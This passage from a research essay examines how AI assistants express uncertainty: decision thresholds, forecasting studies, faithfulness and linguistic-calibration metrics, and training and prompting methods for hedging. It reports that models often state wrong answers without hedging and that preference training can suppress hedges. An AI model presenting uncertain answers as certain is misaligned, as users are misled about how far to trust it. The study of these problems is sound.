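A vague hedge does harm when it pools cases on both sides of the user's threshold. The phrase is harmless if the part costs $50, because everyone should replace it, or if it costs $600, because nobody should. At the lower price, a needless replacement wastes $50, while skipping a needed one costs an extra $950, or 19 times as much. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* gives the same ratio for a patient who wants treatment whenever the risk of disease is at least 5%.

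An assistant usually doesn't know the user's threshold. *Evaluating clinical utility of multi-category outcome risk prediction models* notes that patients and clinicians can have different thresholds for the same disease. Homeowners' thresholds can differ too, since they can easily get different quotes for the same part. If the assistant gives a probability, each person can compare it with their own threshold. Wilks, in *Probability Forecasting, Quantitative Decision Modeling, and the Economic Value of Forecasts*, considers it essential that the forecaster supplies the odds and the person who has to live with the result decides what to do about them. OpenAI's rule of thumb for expressing uncertainty mixes these roles because the assistant has to guess the user's stakes.

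Palmer and Richardson also compared two kinds of forecast from the European weather centre, using rainfall in the summer of 2014. A single detailed forecast predicted whether more than 5 mm of rain would fall in a day. The other forecast gave a probability, based on the share of many model runs that produced that much rain. The single forecast had no value for users with very low or very high thresholds, who would have done better to rely on the usual frequency of such rain. The probabilities helped a much wider range of users. The two forecasts came from different model set-ups, so the comparison doesn't test wording alone, but it shows that an unhedged best guess can fail the same users as a vague hedge.

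### How much accuracy words lose

The boiler example assumes that the adviser can tell a 10% risk from a 50% risk. Defenders of vague language often doubt that anyone can do this for complicated questions. Friedman and colleagues tested whether people can, using 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, in which 1,832 people put numerical probabilities on 380 questions about world politics, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb before a certain date.

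The researchers rounded each forecast to the midpoint of a broader category and recalculated the Brier scores. With three confidence levels, for example, every forecast above 67% became 83.3%. They treated phrases like "we believe" as a two-category scale, because such phrases convey little more than that a claim is more likely true than false. If the forecasters' finer distinctions had been noise, rounding would not have worsened the scores and might even have improved them by making overconfident forecasts less extreme.

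Rounding made the scores worse. The table gives the median increase in error across questions.

| Forecasters | Seven categories (2015 US scale) | Three confidence levels | Two categories ("we believe") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.9% | 7.3% | 22.1% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.6% | 3.6% | 9.9% |
| Trained, working in groups | 0.9% | 11.0% | 30.1% |
| Superforecasters | 1.7% | 54.7% | 141.7% |

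Superforecasters were the top 2% of participants each year. Their average loss with two categories was 562%, partly because their errors were so small to begin with. A 2% forecast for an event that doesn't happen scores 0.0004. Rounding that forecast to 25% changes the score to 0.0625, which is more than 150 times as much but still fairly good. The medians are a better guide to a typical question.

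In these results, a scale of seven well-defined words did much better than "we believe" or "I think". Using the seven words reduced most forecasters' accuracy by about 1%. But the calculation assumes that the reader knows exactly which range each word covers. AI assistants normally don't say what range they mean by "likely", so their users may lose more accuracy than these figures suggest.

In a 2017 preprint of the article, Friedman and colleagues also estimated how many categories forecasters could use before adding more made no detectable difference. More than seven categories were useful on 42% of the questions. The average superforecaster could use about eleven, the number that Kent and Foster had rejected as too fine. For an otherwise average forecaster who was not a superforecaster, their regression implies between three and four, although their test was deliberately strict. Forecasters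 who had training, worked in teams or practised more tended to make finer distinctions, while education and numeracy made almost no difference. Kent's five categories may therefore have been about right for most of his colleagues but too coarse for the best ones.

Less accurate forecasts also lose people money, on average. Palmer and Richardson cite a 1966 result by the meteorologist Allan Murphy that connects accuracy to savings. If homeowners face repair costs from $0 to $1,000, with every price equally common, telling all of them "30%" gives an average Brier score of 0.21. Telling them "10%" or "50%" gives 0.17, an improvement of 19%. The separate figures save these homeowners an average of $20 per decision, which is also 19% of what a perfect forecaster would save them. Any one homeowner could save as much as $100 or nothing, as in the table of prices, so a Brier score can't measure how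 useful a forecast is for a particular decision.

The study has other limits. Its forecasters were volunteers who made their predictions an average of 76 days before the questions closed. They all gave numbers, so the researchers had to simulate verbal forecasts by rounding them. The study shows that fine distinctions can carry real information even on messy questions, but because the forecasters were people, it can't show that a language model's distinctions do.

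### When the adviser knows little

Critics of numerical estimates reply that a precise figure can mislead when the adviser's information is poor. Friedman and colleagues quote the intelligence scholar Mark Lowenthal, who asks what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance "beyond greater conviction", since in both cases the analyst is relying on gut feeling. The US National Intelligence Council wrote in 2007 that it used words because exact numbers "would imply more rigor than we intend". Results from the tournament give this worry some support. When ordinary forecasters gave probabilities near 0% or 100%, rounding them towards the middle slightly improved the median score, a sign that many of these forecasts were too confident.

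In the boiler example, if the assistant wrongly says "50%" to an owner whose real risk is 10%, the owner pays $300 when waiting had an expected cost of $100. The opposite mistake leads an owner to wait, at an expected cost of $500, instead of paying $300. Each mistake has an expected cost of $200, so with a $300 part, the figures do more good than harm as long as the assistant puts more than half of the boilers in the right group.

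That standard is easy to meet, but it gets harder at other prices. If the part costs $200, owners who hear "some risk" should all replace it, and correct figures would save them only $50 on average. Calling a 10% boiler "50%" would now cost its owner $100, and calling a 50% boiler "10%" would cost $300. If the assistant gives the wrong figure for more than a quarter of each group, owners who trust its figures do worse than owners who hear only "some risk". An unreliable number can therefore be worse than a vague word, as the critics claim.

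But an assistant that misclassifies a quarter of the boilers should say "20%" and "40%" instead of "10%" and "50%". Of the boilers it considers low-risk, three quarters have a 10% risk and one quarter have a 50% risk, which averages 20%. By the same calculation, the boilers it considers high-risk average 40%. Owners who act on these figures will do at least as well on average as they would with "some risk", whatever the part costs. With a $300 part, they still save $50. The damage in the previous example came from overconfidence, which the assistant can correct by moving its figures towards the average.

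The psychologist Barbara Mellers, a co-author of the tournament study, accepts that false precision can be a problem. But in an email quoted by the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, she says that using words instead of numbers in geopolitical forecasting makes the forecasts less accurate and loses information from the most accurate and thoughtful forecasters. As a practical answer to Lowenthal's question, the difference between 6 in 10 and 7 in 10 matters to someone whose threshold for acting is 65%, and to hardly anyone else.

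Sometimes the assistant can't tell high-risk boilers from low-risk ones. "About 30%" is then the best single figure, and it is no more useful than "some risk" to someone who takes that phrase to mean about 30%. The assistant can still add that the risk could be anywhere from 10% to 50% and say what would narrow it down. If a plumber could identify the high-risk boilers for $40, an owner facing a $300 repair would pay an average of $240, including the inspection, instead of $300. The inspection would be worth up to $100. "Have a plumber look at it" is good advice here because the assistant has explained what the visit could change.

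Another response to poor information is to ignore the odds and guard against anything that could do serious harm. Tetlock associates a version of this idea with the writer Nassim Taleb, who is sceptical about forecasting rare events. Tetlock agrees that extreme events matter, but objects that nobody has the resources to plan for everything, so people have to set priorities, which requires estimating probabilities. The homeowner has the same problem on a smaller scale, with a roof and a car to maintain as well as a boiler. An assistant that says all three carry "some risk" doesn't help the homeowner decide which to fix first.

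The reply to the critics still depends on whether the assistant can roughly estimate how often it is wrong. If it can't, it has no basis for saying "10%" rather than "20%", and a user has little reason to prefer its figure to a vague word.

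## The view that hedges should match the model's confidence

A hedge is informative only if the assistant doesn't also hedge when it is sure. Several groups of machine-learning researchers therefore care less about how often an assistant hedges than about whether its hedges get stronger as it becomes less certain.

Suppose two assistants each answer 100 questions, get 25 wrong and put "I think" in front of 40 answers. The first hedges the answers it is least sure of, and 20 of those 40 turn out to be wrong, compared with 5 of the 60 it states plainly. The second hedges at random, so a quarter of its answers are wrong with or without "I think". A user who checks only the 40 hedged answers will miss 5 of the first assistant's errors and 15 of the second's.

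Researchers have proposed two standards for telling such assistants apart. Faithfulness compares an assistant's wording with its own uncertainty. Linguistic calibration compares what readers conclude from the wording with the truth.

### Faithfulness

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, give every assertion in an answer two scores between 0 and 1. Decisiveness is the probability that a reader would give the assertion, judging only from the wording. "Barack Obama is an American politician" is fully decisive, while "I think he was born in 1961, but I'm not sure" is much less so. Confidence is how consistently the model gives the same answer. The researchers put the question to the model another 20 times and count the answers that contradict the original one:

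conf(A) = 1 − (contradicting answers ÷ 20)

The faithfulness of an answer with *n* assertions is 1 minus the average gap between the two scores:

faithfulness = 1 − (1/*n*) × Σ |dec(A) − conf(A)|

If 8 of the 20 repeated answers contradict "1961", the model's confidence is 0.6. A flat "1961" then has a decisiveness of 1 and a faithfulness of 0.6. "Probably 1961" has a faithfulness of 0.9 if readers take "probably" to mean 70%. Needless hedging also lowers faithfulness, so "it could be 1961, it's fifty-fifty" scores only 0.5 when all 20 repeated answers agree.

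This kind of confidence is confidence in the statement, which may be about a risk. If a model answers "There is a 40% chance that you miss the second flight" every time it is asked, its confidence in that sentence is 1. It can give the traveller the figure without a further hedge, even though it is uncertain whether the traveller will make the flight. Yona and her co-authors tested only factual questions with a single right answer, where this complication doesn't arise.

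To compare models, they sort the answers into ten bands of confidence, average the faithfulness within each band, and then average the ten results. This gives the cMFG score ("conditional mean faithful generation"), which is 1 for a perfectly faithful model. Without the bands, a model that was sure of nearly everything would look faithful simply because it never hedged.

A model that always sounds certain scores 0.5, which the researchers use as the baseline for wording unrelated to the model's confidence. Some uninformative hedging would score higher than that. By the same formula, a model that called every answer a fifty-fifty guess would score 0.75, because its decisiveness of 0.5 would differ from its confidence by only 0.25 on average. A model that picked its decisiveness at random between 0 and 1 would score about 0.67. A rise from 0.5 to 0.7 can therefore come from hedging everything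 moderately as well as from hedging in the right places.

### Linguistic calibration

Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, start from the reader. In their example, a doctor reads a case report that a model has written and later has to judge what the patient has. After reading, the doctor might give Condition A a probability of 60%. The model is linguistically calibrated for this doctor if such forecasts come true as often as they should. In the simplest version of the definition:

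Pr(the reader's top answer is right | the reader gives it probability β) = β, for every β

A stricter version applies the same test to the whole forecast, including the less likely answers. Both versions depend on how the reader interprets the hedges. If one doctor takes "likely" to mean 60% and another 85%, the same report can be calibrated for only one of them.

The researchers trained Llama 2 7B, a small open model, to meet this standard. They sampled many paragraphs from it on the same topic, then used a stronger model to merge them into one paragraph whose confidence statements reflected how often each claim appeared. If 90% of the samples named the band Alt-J and 5% named Blur, the merged paragraph would give both names with matching confidence. They then trained Llama to write such paragraphs directly.

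The next step was reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training makes those with high rewards more likely. Llama wrote a paragraph, a simulated reader used it to forecast the answer to a related question, and the reward was the logarithm of the probability the reader gave to the right answer. The reward is −0.51 for a probability of 60% and −3.0 for 5%, so a paragraph that misleads the reader gets a much lower reward. Like the Brier score, this reward is best on average when the forecast equals the true probability.

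On trivia questions, people who read the trained model's paragraphs made much better calibrated forecasts, with equal or better accuracy, than people who read paragraphs from versions of Llama trained only to be factual. In tests with simulated readers, the improvement carried over to science questions, biomedical questions and short biographies, none of which the model had been trained on. Its calibration was also comparable to that of GPT-4, which had far more factual knowledge, so a model can evidently learn to express its uncertainty accurately without learning more facts.

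The human readers were told to ignore anything they already knew about the answer, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when people combine a model's hedges with their own knowledge. Band and colleagues also warn that a model could remove its calibration error by attaching its average accuracy to every claim, as Ada did when she said 50% before every trip. They checked for this and found that their model's confidence statements covered a wide range.

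### How a faithful hedge can be miscalibrated

Suppose the traveller with the tight connection asks whether passengers have to go through security again between the two terminals. With fifty minutes, the traveller will catch the flight if they don't and miss it if they do. The model answers that they don't, and 18 of 20 repeated answers agree. "I'm about 90% sure they don't" is therefore a faithful hedge, with a score of 1. It implies a 10% risk of missing the flight, below the traveller's 30% threshold, so the traveller keeps the short connection.

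But the model may have learned its answer from old web pages about airports that have since changed their layout. If only 60% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence on questions like this are right, the risk of missing the flight is 40%, and the traveller should have bought the later flight. "I'm about 60% sure" would have been calibrated and led to the better purchase, yet its faithfulness is only 0.7.

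An assistant can also be calibrated without being faithful. If it says "I'm 75% sure" before every answer and is right three times out of four, it is calibrated, but it is unfaithful whenever its confidence in a particular answer is higher or lower than 75%.

### Asking a model to hedge

The easiest way to get better hedges is to ask for them. Yona and colleagues told five models from OpenAI and Google to hedge exactly when they were uncertain. On PopQA, a set of questions that includes many obscure people and works, Gemini Ultra's cMFG score rose from 0.54 to 0.70, but none of the other four models scored above 0.58. On Natural Questions, a set of real users' queries, no model scored above 0.59. Adding worked examples raised GPT-4's score on PopQA to 0.63 but lowered Gemini Ultra's to 0.53. The models often hedged answers that they repeated consistently and gave inconsistent answers without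 hedging.

*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with 16 models and ten sets of questions. Without added instructions, the models hardly hedged, and their average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. With the simple instruction that worked best on each set, the averages ranged from 0.50 to 0.62. The wording of the instruction made little difference. Across the question sets, only two of the 16 models showed a clear correlation between how decisive they sounded and how confident they were.

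Newer models do somewhat better when their hedges are compared with whether their answers are correct. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, collected human ratings of hedged sentences and trained a small program to convert hedges into probabilities. On SimpleQA, a hard set of factual questions, instructing the models to hedge cut calibration error from 0.48 to 0.34 for GPT-5 mini and from 0.30 to 0.19 for the open model Qwen3-235B, but only from 0.66 to 0.63 for gpt-oss-120b, another open model. Qwen's discrimination rose from 0.51, about chance level, to 0.70. The benefit of asking for hedges depends heavily on the model, and a gap of 0.34 between expressed confidence and accuracy is still very large.

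### MetaFaith: better instructions

The *MetaFaith* method also relies on instructions, but a language model writes them. Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to draft instructions based on metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking. The most effective kind describes the model as highly sensitive to what it does and doesn't know, and includes examples of uncertain language. A developer puts the text into the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question. The method needs no retraining and works with models whose internals are secret.

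The table gives cMFG scores on PopQA with the instructions Claude wrote. For the column "Examples only", the researchers removed the metacognitive description and kept the examples of hedging.

| Model | No instruction | Simple instruction | Examples only | Full MetaFaith |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
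| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.74 |

Across all ten question sets, the method raised average scores by up to 0.24 over the simple instruction and left accuracy largely unchanged. About 60% to 70% of the gain comes from the examples, so much of the benefit may come from showing the model a wider range of hedges. The metacognitive description adds 0.04 to 0.07.

No score in the table exceeds the 0.75 that a model would get by calling everything fifty-fifty, so we can't conclude from the scores alone that the hedges ended up in the right places. Human judges preferred the MetaFaith answers to those from the simple instruction 83% of the time, which is some separate support. But they were judging reliability and helpfulness, and a preference for an answer is weaker evidence than a better decision would be.

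The researchers also improved the 2024 study's method of scoring decisiveness. Scores from the original method had a correlation of only 0.21 with human ratings of the same hedges, while scores from their version had a correlation of 0.67. The exact scores from 2024 are therefore less reliable than the general finding that models hedge in the wrong places.

They then tried methods meant to match a model's confidence to its accuracy. Two of these reduced cMFG from 0.51–0.62 to 0.10–0.29, while a third, temperature scaling, had mixed effects. The security example shows that correcting a model's confidence can make its hedge less faithful, so some conflict is to be expected. But the lowest cMFG scores are possible only if some of the ten confidence bands are empty, so part of the drop may reflect where the methods placed their confidence estimates rather than how the answers sounded.

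### Faithful Uncertainty Tuning: training on hedged answers

Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, change the model itself. They build its training examples from its own answers, in five steps:

1. Sample an answer from the model.
2. Split it into assertions.
3. Estimate the model's confidence in each assertion from how often its other answers contradict it.
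4. Choose a hedge that fits that confidence.
5. Rewrite the answer with the hedge in it.

The hedges come from a fixed scale based on studies of how people understand such words. "Possible" means 40% to 55% confidence, "likely" 55% to 70%, "quite likely" 70% to 80%, "very likely" 80% to 90%, and "certain" anything above 90%. That top category is too broad for the student with the visa question, who should check the embassy's website unless the assistant is at least 98.75% sure. If the assistant were 95% sure, she would read "It is certain that you don't need a visa", skip the check, and accept an expected loss of €20 to save €5 worth of her time.

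This training doesn't require the right answers, because the hedges describe only how consistent the model's answers are. Eikema and her co-authors took ten answers to each of 5,654 PopQA questions and tested two ways of adding the hedge. Either another model worked it into the sentence, or a stock phrase such as "It is likely" followed the answer. The table shows cMFG scores on other PopQA questions.

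| Model | No instruction | Told to hedge | Trained, hedge at the end | Trained, hedge woven in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

The larger OLMo model did almost as well on two sets of questions it had not trained on, scoring 0.76 on Natural Questions and 0.77 on TriviaQA. Its accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points. Preparing the data took 15 hours and training took about 2.5 hours on a single high-end graphics processor, so the method needs little computation by the standards of the field.

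These scores are only slightly above the 0.75 that a uniform fifty-fifty hedge would get, but the hedges do vary in the examples that Eikema and colleagues print. The trained model writes that Woody Allen was "very likely" the director of *Anything Else*. Asked who directed *Two of Us*, it replies, "It is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director". The second reply sounds odd because people seldom offer an answer just to call it unlikely. It could still be useful, since a name with a 25% chance of being right gives the user somewhere to start looking, provided the user understands that the model has no better candidate.

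This kind of training can also go out of date. The hedges are based on answers the researchers sampled at one point, and later training may add new facts to the model without changing the old hedges.

### Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration: rewriting answers

*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that edits a model's answers without changing the model. For each question, the system collects 20 answers, groups those with the same meaning and takes one from the largest group. It estimates confidence from the share of answers in that group, the probabilities the model gave to its words, or how confident the original wording sounds.

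The system next corrects this estimate with a formula that the researchers fit to questions with known answers:

corrected log-odds = *w* × (original log-odds) + *b*

Log-odds are the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). With *w* = 1 and *b* = −1.8, for example, a confidence of 90% becomes 60%, the correction needed in the traveller's question about security. Finally, the system looks up the five hedges whose usual strength is closest to the corrected figure, and a language model uses them to rewrite the answer.

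This system aims at the truth, although the researchers also use the word "faithfulness". They call an answer faithful if a reader would not be very surprised to learn whether it was right. This differs from matching the model's own confidence.

They tested five open models on exam questions (MMLU), reading comprehension (SQuAD 2.0) and questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). The table shows averages over the five models. Confidence is based on agreement among the 20 answers, the signal that worked best. Three of the models also acted as readers and rated how confident each answer sounded.

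| Measure | Questions | Original answers | Told to hedge | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | MMLU | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| | SQuAD 2.0 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| | TruthfulQA | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Discrimination | MMLU | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| | SQuAD 2.0 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| | TruthfulQA | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

Telling the models to hedge barely reduced the calibration error on average, and on MMLU it made two of the five models slightly worse. Rewriting cut the error by roughly half. Discrimination improved much less, and the score of 0.59 on SQuAD is still not far above chance.

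The difference probably arises because the original answers sounded much too sure. Lowering the confidence of nearly every answer brings it closer to the average accuracy, even if the system can barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The correction formula can't improve how well confidence sorts right answers from wrong ones, because with a positive *w* it keeps all the answers in the same order. Any better sorting has to come from the agreement among the 20 answers.

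The system also needs questions with known answers, for which it used the first 30% of each test set. A correction fitted to one set also reduced the error on the other two, though by varying amounts. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that obtaining 20 answers to every question is expensive.

### Whether hedge words keep their meaning

All of these methods assign hedges a strength that people would recognise. A model might instead use its own scale. If it consistently said "perhaps" only when it was 90% confident, a regular user could learn to treat the word as a sign of high confidence.

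In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested this possibility with 13 models and 11 sets of questions. They defined a word's meaning for a model as the model's average confidence in the sentences where it uses that word. They calculated this average on one group of questions, then measured how far it was from the model's confidence in new sentences with the same word.

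The average gap was between 0.08 and 0.16, depending on the model, when the new sentences came from the same set of questions, and between 0.12 and 0.29 when they came from a different set. For GPT-5 it rose from 0.11 to 0.26, so a user who had learned from history questions that its "likely" meant 80% could be off by about 26 percentage points when asking about mathematics. Most models were more confident when using the same word on sets of questions they answered more accurately, so the same hedge tends to mean more doubt in harder subjects.

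Most models seemed to keep their hedging words in a similar order from one set to another. The rank correlation, which is 1 when the order is identical, was 0.86 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.88 for Qwen3-32B. But these figures fell to 0.39 and 0.27 when the absence of a hedge was no longer counted as one of the "words". These two models distinguish fairly reliably between hedging and not hedging, but much less reliably between a weak hedge and a strong one. Ulmer and colleagues found even less consistency when they compared wording with correctness in five commercial models. In some cases the strength of the wording matched the correctness of the answers perfectly, and in others stronger wording went with answers that were less often correct.

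Even a model that knew its own confidence exactly could have difficulty choosing a fitting word for it. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested only the choice of words, by giving nine models the probabilities. Each model saw 100 numbers representing another system's forecasts of an event, such as a flood, cancer or a good restaurant meal. It had to choose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the forecast was.

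How likely an event is and how certain the forecast is are separate properties. If a 25% forecast is based on 50 past cases, the true probability could easily be anywhere from 15% to 40%, but if it is based on 950 cases, the true probability is probably within three points of 25%.

The models usually chose the same phrase when given the same numbers again, but their choices fit the numbers less well. In this study, a model loses calibration points for using phrases out of order, such as saying "likely" for a lower probability than one it calls "unlikely", or for leaving some phrases unused. The models did worse at describing certainty than likelihood, and changing only the subject of the forecast could change their scores. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, improved the order slightly but made the choices much less consistent.

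Certainty was harder to describe partly because the differences were so small. The spread of forecasts based on 850 cases is only about 6% wider than with 950 cases, and nobody could reliably see that difference in 100 sampled numbers. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues therefore repeated the test, giving the models the exact probability and number of cases. The subject then had less influence on the models' phrases, but the phrases still didn't match the numbers. The problem seems to lie at least partly in putting the numbers into words.

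Six of the nine models were small, with between four and eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so larger ones may do better. The results still support using a fixed table of words and ranges, like the one Eikema and her co-authors used, rather than letting the model choose the words. An assistant that already has a probability could also state it directly.

### When the model's confidence is wrong

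The main objection to faithfulness is that users care about whether an answer is true, not how confident the model is. If the model is confident but wrong, a faithful hedge conveys that misplaced confidence to the user.

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, accept that this will happen. They call such cases "honest mistakes" and think that only more knowledge can reduce them. They still favor faithful hedges because they consider the alternatives worse or unachievable. To avoid all errors, a model would need to separate its right answers from its wrong ones almost perfectly, and they doubt that models can do this. Matching words to confidence is easier because both come from the model, so it doesn't require knowing whether the answer is right.

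As evidence, they report that in the studies they review, the best ways of extracting confidence from a model typically score between 0.70 and 0.85 on discrimination. They then simulate a model that gets 25% of its answers wrong and has a discrimination of 0.71. To cut its errors to 5% by staying silent when unsure, this model would have to withhold 52% of its correct answers. At 0.85 it would still withhold about 28%, and the loss becomes small only at 0.95 or above.

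If a model is 60% confident in each of a group of answers, and 60% of them are right, withholding them all deprives users of the correct answers as well as the wrong ones. But if the model says "I think it's X, but I'm only about 60% sure", users still get every answer and can decide whether 60% is enough. Yona and colleagues compare this to trusting a doctor who clearly separates a firm diagnosis from a hypothesis.

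This is a good argument against silence, but it assumes that answers given with 60% confidence are right about 60% of the time. When Yeh and colleagues tested five models, the average agreement among repeated answers was 89% on MMLU, where 72% of the answers were right; 88% on SQuAD, where 56% were right; and 81% on TruthfulQA, where 49% were right. Hedges that matched this agreement exactly would have overstated the models' accuracy by 17 to 32 percentage points. The case of the traveller who hears "90% sure" when the real figure is 60% is therefore plausible, at least with small open models.

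For someone who has to make a decision, calibration should take priority over faithfulness to the model's confidence when the two conflict. An honest report of that confidence is still useful because a developer can compare it with outcomes and correct it, as the rewriting system does. When nobody has collected the right answers, developers can't make that correction, and a faithful hedge may be the best the assistant can offer. The assistant should then say that it is reporting its own confidence, which may be too high.

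Good scores can also be misleading. Yona, Geva and Matias warn that a model could learn to hedge whenever a question contains a rare name. Those hedges would often look faithful, since models tend to have learned less about obscure subjects, but they would be wrong for any obscure fact the model had learned.

They add that a single confidence score leaves out why the model is unsure. A user can respond to "It depends on what you meant" by clarifying the question, and to "I don't recall" by looking the answer up. A model could tell the traveller it is "60% sure" either because it doesn't know which terminal the first flight uses or because it doesn't know where the security checks are. The traveller could find the terminal on the ticket, but would need to check the airport's website for the security checks.

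## How much assistants hedge on questions of fact

AI assistants seldom hedge on questions of fact unless someone asks them to, even when they are wrong, and many reward models give hedged answers lower scores. People who find assistants vague often blame alignment training. They say that a language model learns facts from its first training on text, and that later training to be helpful, honest and safe teaches it to obscure them with "might" and "it depends". If so, assistants should hedge many answers that they get right, and they should hedge more after alignment training than before it. This is easiest to test on questions of fact, because researchers can check the answers, and most of the evidence on such questions is against this explanation.

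### Hedges on right and wrong answers

Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They preregistered their hypotheses and analysis plan before scoring any answers. Each question came in two forms. For example, one form asked which tribe Geronimo was a chief of, and the other left out his name. The prompts didn't mention uncertainty, so any hedges were the kind an ordinary user would see. Two raters marked an answer as hedged if it contained wording such as "I think" or "might".

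The models attempted 1,169 answers. The published percentages work out to these counts:

| | Hedged | Not hedged | Share hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 128 | 390 | 24.7% |
| Right answers | 72 | 579 | 11.1% |
| Share wrong | 64.0% | 40.2% | |

Hedges were more common on wrong answers than on correct ones, so a hedge was some sign that an answer was wrong. But 75.3% of the wrong answers had no hedge. That share ranged from 60.8% for Google's Gemma 4 31B to 82.5% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super. It was 80.9% for Gemma 3 27B, so two generations of the same family can differ by 20 percentage points.

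Sadi and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.56, just above chance, for how well hedging distinguishes wrong answers from right ones. In about 70% of random pairs of one wrong and one right answer, either both are hedged or neither is. Only the wrong answer is hedged in 22% of pairs, and only the right answer in 8%. Adding half of the 70% to the 22% gives an AUROC of 0.57, which the few answers with emphatic wording such as "definitely" lower to 0.56.

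A user who reads hedges as warnings would check the 200 hedged answers, find 128 mistakes, and accept the other 390 answers unchecked. Checking 200 answers at random would find about 89 mistakes, so the hedges do help the user find mistakes. But they rarely change what the user should do. If a mistake would cost €10 and a check costs less than about €4, the user should check every answer, because even the unhedged ones are wrong 40% of the time. If a check costs more than €6.40, even the hedged answers aren't worth checking. The hedges help only when a check costs between those two amounts.

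When a question was incomplete, the models asked for the missing detail or declined to answer 33.7% of the time. Otherwise they guessed, and their error rate was 52.0%, compared with 39.1% on complete questions. They hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22.3% of those to complete ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. OpenAI's Model Spec recommends attempting an answer and saying what further information would improve it, but the models stated an assumption or mentioned the missing context in only 27 of 471 attempts.

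The 75.3% is an upper limit because the raters counted hedges such as "likely" and "generally" as plain statements. The raters also often disagreed about wording until they reread their definitions and scored it again. The instructions asked for accurate and concise answers, which may have discouraged hedging. The questions were hard, and 14 of them referred to answer options that the models never saw. The study doesn't compare any model before and after alignment training, so it can't show why the models answer as they do.

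### Figures for proprietary models

None of those five models is a leading proprietary one. *MRI-Eval* (Radau, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 from OpenAI and Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 from Anthropic, although both companies have since released newer models. It also tested the open model Llama 3.3 70B. Radau asked each model 1,365 questions about magnetic resonance imaging, many of them about one manufacturer's scanners. Without answer options to choose from, the proprietary models got 58% to 61% right and Llama got 37%. For every model, hedging predicted which answers were wrong no better than chance, with a discrimination of about 0.50.

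A discrimination score of 0.50 can mean that a model hedges at random or that it hardly hedges. For a yes-or-no signal, the score is 0.5 plus half the difference between the hedging rates on wrong and right answers. A model that hedged 2% of its wrong answers and none of its right ones would score only 0.51, even though every hedge marked a mistake. In either case, users would get almost no useful warning of mistakes. The subject is narrow, and Radau describes the analysis only briefly, so the result may not hold for everyday questions.

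In an early version of this test, some replies gave no answer because the question didn't name a scanner. When Radau added a sentence naming one, the share of such replies fell from 1.7% to 0.07%. A hedge about a missing fact should disappear once the user supplies the fact, and almost all of these did.

Proprietary models do much better when the prompt invites them to express doubt. *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues* (2026) describes a test with questions about videos, in which a model could give a definite answer, offer a guess or refuse. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra was right in 92.3% of its 766 definite answers and 65.5% of its 377 guesses, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash was right in 91.7% of 840 and 67.4% of 168. From these counts, the choice between answering and guessing has a discrimination of about 0.71 for the OpenAI model and 0.66 for Google's. Refusals were informative too, since 85.1%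 of the OpenAI model's and 78.1% of Google's were on questions the researchers had classed as unanswerable.

The models and tasks differ too much to attribute the whole improvement to the prompt. But these models evidently have some information about when they are likely to be wrong, and they can include it in their answers when prompted.

Models may also hedge sensibly but too rarely. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) reports how accurate two open models were with different kinds of wording, in a test where a supplied text could contradict what the model had learned.

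| Wording | Qwen answers | Right | Llama answers | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I am confident", "certainly" | 626 | 79.9% | 1,025 | 70.9% |
| "I believe", "likely" | 120 | 41.7% | 484 | 51.2% |
| "Not sure", "possibly" | 99 | 28.3% | 237 | 30.0% |
| None of these | 1,758 | 58.7% | 712 | 61.1% |

Both models were right more often when they used words that expressed more confidence. But Qwen used none of these words in 67% of its answers, and those answers were right less often than the ones it called certain. A reader who took a plain statement from Qwen as a sign of confidence would therefore trust it too much.

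Telling models to hedge doesn't make the finer distinctions between their hedges reliable either. When Liu and Cohan did this, Gemini 3.1 Pro used different hedges at nearly the same level of confidence. Its average confidence for each hedge typically differed from its overall average by only about 8% of that average.

### How preference training discourages hedges

Preference training can remove hedges even if nobody intends it to. In the standard method, the difference between the scores *r* that a reward model gives to two answers A and B predicts which one the judges will choose:

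P(judges prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

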